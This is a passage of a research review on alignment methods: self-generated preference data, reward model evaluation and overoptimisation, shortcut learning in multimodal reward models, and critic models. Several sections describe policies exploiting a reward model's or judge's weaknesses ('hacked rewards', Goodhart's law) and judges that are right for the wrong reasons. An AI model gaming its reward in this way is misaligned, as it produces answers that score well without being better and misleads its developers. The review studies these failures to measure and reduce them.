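Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the improvement comes from the rule rather than from memorised values. The last column shows that, without the rule, the trained model gave harmful answers to plain prompts more than four times as often as before, although the difference was small (12.5% against 11.2%) in a version that started from less filtered chat data. A developer who uses such a model therefore has to supply a good rule every time.

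The model also has to refuse harmful rules. When the researchers gave it such rules, it produced harmful answers 0.9% of the time, down from 7.9%. They acknowledge that short written rules are easy to misread, and that their method governs what a model writes, not its use of tools or its internal states.

### Self-Steering Optimization: preferences without labels

SoFA used answers from a stronger model. In *Self-Steering Optimization*, Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead tried to get preference data from the model being trained. They mostly used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer in each pair and lowers that of the worse one. In good DPO data, the preferred answer is really better and the rejected one is something the model might say, since there is little to gain from discouraging an answer it would never give.

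The method has four steps:

1. For each question $x$, a language model writes a good principle and a bad one. The good principle might ask for a direct answer with clear reasoning, and the bad one for something vague and off the subject.
2. The model in training answers three times: with the good principle ($y^+$), with the bad principle ($y^-$), and with neither ($y^o$).
3. A copy of the model learns from these answers to produce better pairs. This copy is the "data generator".
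4. The generator writes the preference data, and the original model trains on it.

The third step is the new part. If $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the question with the good and the bad principle attached, the generator minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}^+=L_{\text{base}}(x^+,y^+,y^-)+\gamma L_{\text{sft}}(x^+,y^+)$$

$$\mathcal{L}^-=L_{\text{base}}(x^-,y^o,y^+)+\gamma L_{\text{sft}}(x^-,y^o)$$

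$L_{\text{base}}$ is the DPO loss, with the preferred answer listed before the rejected one. $L_{\text{sft}}$ is ordinary training on a single answer, with a small weight $\gamma = 0.1$ to keep the process stable. The first loss trains the generator to write good answers under the good principle. Under the bad principle, the second loss favours the model's ordinary answer over the good one, so the "bad" answers stay close to what the model would normally say. Results were worse when the researchers replaced the ordinary answer with the deliberately bad answer $y^-$.

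They compared the method with UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset, and with contrasting principles used without the trained generator. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares answers with reference answers. IPO is an alternative to DPO.

| Model and algorithm | Before | UltraFeedback | Principles alone | Self-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
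| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 20.6 | 22.0 | 29.5 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2 7B, DPO | 20.1 | 20.2 | 37.7 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, IPO | 20.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2 7B, IPO | 20.1 | 43.9 | 44.8 | 46.2 |

The trained generator helped in all four cases. Its large lead over UltraFeedback under DPO shrank to two or three points under IPO, so most of that lead came from the choice of algorithm. The results also don't show that the method beats human labels, because UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4, according to the group's survey. On models that had already been through full post-training, the gains with Llama 3 were smaller, from 20.1 to 25.6 under DPO.

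Xiang and colleagues describe the method as working without human annotation or external models. But in the main experiments, a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote the principles. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote them instead, Llama 3's score fell by only one point, but Qwen2's fell from 43.0 to 38.6.

### The risk of reinforcing errors

With such methods, a model that learns from its own judgements may become more confident in its mistakes. Cao and colleagues note in their survey that alignment training often makes a model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether it is right, which undermines methods that treat confidence as a signal. Repeated training on its own output can then make the model's answers more extreme and less varied. A model acting as judge also tends to favour longer answers and its own writing. If the judge stays fixed while the model it judges improves,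 that model may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

In experiments by Ren and colleagues, training a model only on its own answers could make its predictions sharper than before. In two of the three models, it also moved the predictions further from those of the original model than training on conflicting facts did. The best-performing training mixtures changed the predictions the least.

Xiang and colleagues agree that self-judgement often leads to inaccurate preferences and "hacked rewards". Their method removes this source of error by taking the label from the principle behind each answer instead of asking the model which answer is better. But if a model cannot solve a problem, an answer produced under a principle of careful reasoning may still be wrong, and the method will label it as the good one. To check the labels, they had GPT-4 judge a sample of 200 questions. GPT-4 rated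 the labels at least as accurate as those from principles alone, but it is itself a model with the biases that the survey describes.

The survey's more convincing remedies use information from outside the model, such as search results or a program's output. These work best when an answer is either right or wrong. For open-ended requests, developers still rely largely on a model's estimate of what people would prefer.

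## What did the group find out about reward models?

That estimate usually comes from a reward model. In 2024 and 2025 Han's group, working with Xiaohongshu, studied whether the usual test of a reward model predicts what happens when developers optimise against that model. The group also built reward models for Chinese and for questions about images.

### How a reward model works

A reward model usually starts out as a language model. Developers replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the score $r(x,y)$ of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. They then train it on preference data, here pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Most use the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

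$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes them towards the right order. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a single score has no meaning by itself.

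The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of new pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. RewardBench, a widely used English test, works this way.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy (the language model they want to improve) writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The policy itself doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and small updates make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy $\pi_0$, so that PPO maximises

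$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where KL measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Both methods optimise for high scores, whether or not the answers deserve them. If a reward model gives slightly higher scores to answers with a confident tone, the policy will learn to sound confident. Past some point, its answers may get worse while their scores continue to rise. This is called overoptimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

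### Does accuracy predict the result?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, put this to the test in a paper for the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference. Nobody can look up what people would think of millions of answers, so they followed earlier work on overoptimisation and let a reward model play the part of the true standard:

1. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-instruct-8B on about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each one.
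2. They treated each model in turn as the true, or "golden", standard and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations.
3. They measured how accurately each substitute matched the golden model's preferences on RewardBench.
4. They optimised Llama-3-instruct-8B against each reward model on RewardBench's 2,733 distinct prompts, using best-of-1,280 sampling and PPO with no penalty, and had the golden model score the results.

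Their measure of success is the normalised drop ratio:

$$\mathrm{NDR}=\frac{G_{\text{sub}}-G_0}{G_{\text{gold}}-G_0}$$

Each $G$ is an average golden score: $G_0$ for the starting policy, $G_{\text{sub}}$ for the policy optimised for the substitute, and $G_{\text{gold}}$ for the policy optimised for the golden model with the same settings. If these are 1, 2.5 and 3, the ratio is 0.75. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better, and a negative one means that optimising for the substitute lowered the golden score.

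| Relation between accuracy and outcome | Best-of-$n$ | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate model's policy | 0.633 | 0.517 |

The abstract's phrase "weak positive correlation" understates the result, since many researchers would call 0.753 strong and 0.610 moderate. There is stronger evidence for the paper's other main claim, that reward models with similar accuracy can produce quite different policies. The last row of the table matters most to a developer choosing one reward model. It would be 1 if the most accurate model always produced the best policy, and 0.5 if its policy always came second.

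The PPO result is also less stable than it looks in the table. When Wen and colleagues varied the penalty in a later experiment, the run with no penalty gave a Spearman correlation of only 0.484, and they don't explain the gap. A penalty of 0.05 raised the correlation to 0.669, but the policy from the most accurate reward model then tended to rank lower.

They also looked for test data that would predict the outcome better. The most informative pairs for best-of-$n$ consisted of a middling answer and a poor one. For PPO, they consisted of a very good answer and a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the policy further, into a range where the reward model has to tell good answers from better ones. The subject of the prompts mattered too. Accuracy on maths prompts predicted the results on maths fairly well under best-of-$n$ (0.610) but hardly at all under PPO (0.145).

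Their main practical suggestion is to test with more answers per prompt. Going from two answers to five raised the correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-$n$ and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO, and other ways of comparing the rankings added a little more. These gains are small, and for best-of-$n$, RewardBench's original pairs still did better than any of the five-answer measures. For a fixed total number of answers, more answers per prompt generally worked better than more prompts. With a fixed budget for noisy human comparisons, the extra answers helped for best-of-$n$ but made no clear difference for PPO.

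### A model of the noise

To explain how errors turn into overoptimisation, Wen and colleagues start from a simple assumption. The reward model's score $r$ is the true score $r^*$ plus independent noise $z$:

$$r=r^*+z$$

Suppose that both parts follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and that their standard deviations are $\sigma_r$ for the true score and $\sigma$ for the noise. The reward model misjudges a pair when the difference in noise outweighs the true difference. The paper gives the accuracy as an integral and solves it numerically, but it simplifies to

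$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\pi$ is the ordinary constant. An answer picked for its high score is likely to be both good and lucky. On average, the real part of its score is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r^*]}{\mathbb{E}[r]}=\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}$$

| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy | Share of the apparent gain that is real |
|---|---|---|
| Half of $\sigma_r$ | 85% | 80% |
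| Equal to $\sigma_r$ | 75% | 50% |
| Twice $\sigma_r$ | 65% | 20% |

In this model, accuracy alone determines the share. True quality always rises with the score, but more slowly.

Some of the measured reward models lay well off the predicted curve, and combinations with similar accuracy had different outcomes. The golden model's scores hardly fell as optimisation went on when it was trained on unflipped labels, but they eventually dropped for nearly all the substitutes when 15% of its training labels were flipped. Independent noise cannot cause such a drop. Wen and colleagues suggest that other forms of Goodhart's law were involved but do not establish which. One likely reason is that a reward model's errors depend on the answer. A bias towards a certain style may rarely matter in an ordinary test pair, but a policy under optimisation will produce more and more of that style.

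The experiment is seriously limited because its "true" standard was itself a reward model. All ten models shared a base model and most of their training labels. If they all overrated long answers, long answers counted as truly better, and the experiment could not detect the problem. Random label flips are also simpler than the mistakes of real annotators. As a check, the researchers used reward models released by others for best-of-32 sampling and had GPT-4o grade the answers on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Models with higher RewardBench accuracy again tended to do better, and models with similar accuracy again gave varying results, though this check still relied on a model's judgement.

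### Cheems: human judgements in Chinese

The group's next project, *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), used human judges. It produced a Chinese test of reward models, CheemsBench, and a training set, CheemsPreference. The test has 1,146 prompts from existing Chinese datasets and 1,346 instructions from real users. The researchers followed the accuracy study's advice by giving each prompt five answers, which come from a range of models.

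Annotators made five comparisons per prompt, each between three of the answers. Such comparisons can contradict each other. For example, one may put A above B, another B above C, and a third C above A. An algorithm finds these cycles and merges the answers in each into one group of equal quality until none remain. It then produces a ranking with ties. About a fifth of the human judgements conflicted with the final rankings. When GPT-4o judged the same answers, the figures were 26% on the open prompts and 32% on the human instructions.

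The best existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, did far worse here than on RewardBench. The other rows are models that the group trained from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Open prompts | Human instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.938 | 0.754 | 0.748 |
| Human labels only | 0.897 | 0.852 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4o labels only | 0.822 | 0.778 | 0.743 |
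| GPT-4o labels, filtered | 0.909 | 0.837 | 0.821 |
| Full CheemsPreference | 0.919 | 0.857 | 0.832 |

Skywork's drop could have causes other than the language. The answers in CheemsBench may be closer in quality, and people disagree about which they prefer. When Wen and colleagues trained reward models on other public datasets, the model trained on the best English dataset beat the one trained on the best Chinese dataset on both halves of the Chinese test, so data quality seems to matter at least as much as language.

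To build the training set, the researchers had people label answers to 3,260 prompts and had GPT-4o compare every pair of answers for a larger set of 27,861 prompts. They trained a reward model on the human labels and used it to filter GPT-4o's. Because a reward model gives each answer a single number, it cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so it can resolve such contradictions in GPT-4o's labels. Filtering raised accuracy by six points on the open prompts and eight on the human instructions. A separate step balanced the pairs so that the longer answer was not usually the preferred one.

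The group's model leads Skywork's partly because its human-labelled training data follow the same annotation procedure as the test. Trained on the human labels alone, it scored 0.852 and 0.823, and adding almost nine times as many comparisons from GPT-4o gained less than a point. On RewardBench, where the group had no such advantage, its model scored slightly below Skywork's.

Wen and colleagues found better evidence for CheemsBench itself when they used 26 public reward models to pick the best of 32 answers. CheemsBench predicted the results better than RewardBench did, including on 87 new Chinese instructions where people judged the answers. It also did better than a version labeled by GPT-4o instead of people.

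### Reward models that ignore the picture

A reward model may also score well by learning a quirk of its data. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of this in multimodal reward models, which judge answers to questions about images. They trained models from InternVL2-8B on each of three preference datasets, then tested every model on all three. Average accuracy was 91.4% on new examples from the model's own dataset and 68.1% on the other two.

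They then trained and tested models on text alone. These models lost only 1.2 points on their own dataset, so the right answer was mostly guessable without the picture. In one dataset, POVID, the rejected answers were correct answers with invented details added, so a model could learn to mark down any description that the question hadn't asked for. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on POVID's own test but 47.8%, which is below chance, when tested on one of the other datasets. Answer length explained only a little of the text-only models' success, since they still did well when the preferred and rejected answers were equally long.

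To measure the damage, Li and colleagues split the unfamiliar test examples into those each text-only model got right and those it got wrong. Although the ordinary multimodal model was also given the picture, it was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the examples the text-only model got wrong.

Their remedy uses the text-only model during training. Both models see each example, and the multimodal model's loss on that example is multiplied by

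$$w=\frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{multi}}+L_{\text{text}}}$$

$L_{\text{text}}$ and $L_{\text{multi}}$ are the losses of the two models. If the text-only model does well on an example, with a loss of 0.1 against the other model's 0.3, the weight is 0.25. If it does badly, with a loss of 1.2 against 0.3, the weight is 0.8. Training therefore concentrates on examples that require the image. Developers discard the text-only model after training, so the finished reward model needs no extra compute to run.

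Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell slightly, to 90.2%. The reweighted reward models also chose better answers from 64 candidates in all nine comparisons. In one comparison, the policy scored 43.4 on MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, without a reward model, 39.9 with an ordinary one, and 44.5 with the reweighted one.

### Critics that give reasons

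A single score doesn't show whether a reward model has used a shortcut. Two other papers with Han as a coauthor train critics, which explain in words what is wrong with an answer. *Critic-CoT* (2024), by Xin Zheng and others, trains a model without human-labelled data to check mathematical solutions step by step, then uses its verdicts to discard bad solutions or revise them. *RefCritic* (2025), by Qiaoyu Tang and others, uses reinforcement learning to reward a critic both for judging correctly whether a solution is right and for writing comments that help another model correct its solution. Without the second reward, a critic could learn to guess the verdict and write unhelpful comments.

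### How other researchers have responded

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, appears to offer the strongest evidence against the group's doubts about accuracy. It introduced a harder test in which a reward model must usually pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, scores on this test had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling on tasks such as maths, coding and general knowledge. The comparable figure in the group's study was 0.752. Many of the tasks behind the 0.87 figure have checkable answers, so it depends less on treating a reward model's scores as the truth. But the models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation.

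With PPO the picture was different. Malik and colleagues ran it with 17 reward models on a policy called Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 before training. Four of the results show the pattern (the last two columns average different sets of tasks):

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, good score | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu base, mediocre score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
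| Tulu base, trained on flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama base, highest score | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

A very bad reward model ruined the policy, but above a moderate score, further increases made almost no difference. The reward model with the highest score barely improved the policy, apparently because it came from a different base model. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary for this kind of training but "not sufficient", which is close to the group's position. They cite the accuracy study twice, once in a survey of evaluation methods and once as work on whether accuracy predicts later performance.

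In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) treats the poor match between test scores and training results as a known problem, and cites a paper by Wen and others that is probably the accuracy study. Gehrmann argues that reward models repeat mistakes familiar from older research on automatic evaluation, and recommends that tests also check calibration, or whether the gap between two scores reflects how likely the preference is to be right. The group's results give little support to this remedy, because their measure of calibration error correlated only very weakly with the outcome (0.173 for best-of-$n$ and 0.063 for PPO).

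Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen group, make a different criticism of accuracy in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They study models that write out reasons before choosing an answer, and measure how many of human experts' reasons each model also finds. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini found little more than half as many of the experts' reasons. In one example, both preferred the advertisement that kept to a length limit, but o3 checked the length, while o3-mini praised the emoji and a line saying the text was short enough.

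Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", a term that safety researchers normally use for a model that hides its real goals during training. Here it just means being right for the wrong reasons. Training a judge only to choose correctly cut the share of expert reasons it found from 25% to 21%. When the judge also earned reward for matching the experts' reasons, the share rose to 37%, and a policy trained with that judge scored 69% instead of 62% on creative writing. The paper's main text does not cite the accuracy study, though two of its authors, Bowen Yu and Junyang Lin, have written other papers with Han's group. Wang and colleagues' method needs reasons written by people. They doubt that models can supply these yet, because even the strongest models they tested found only about 40% of the experts' reasons.
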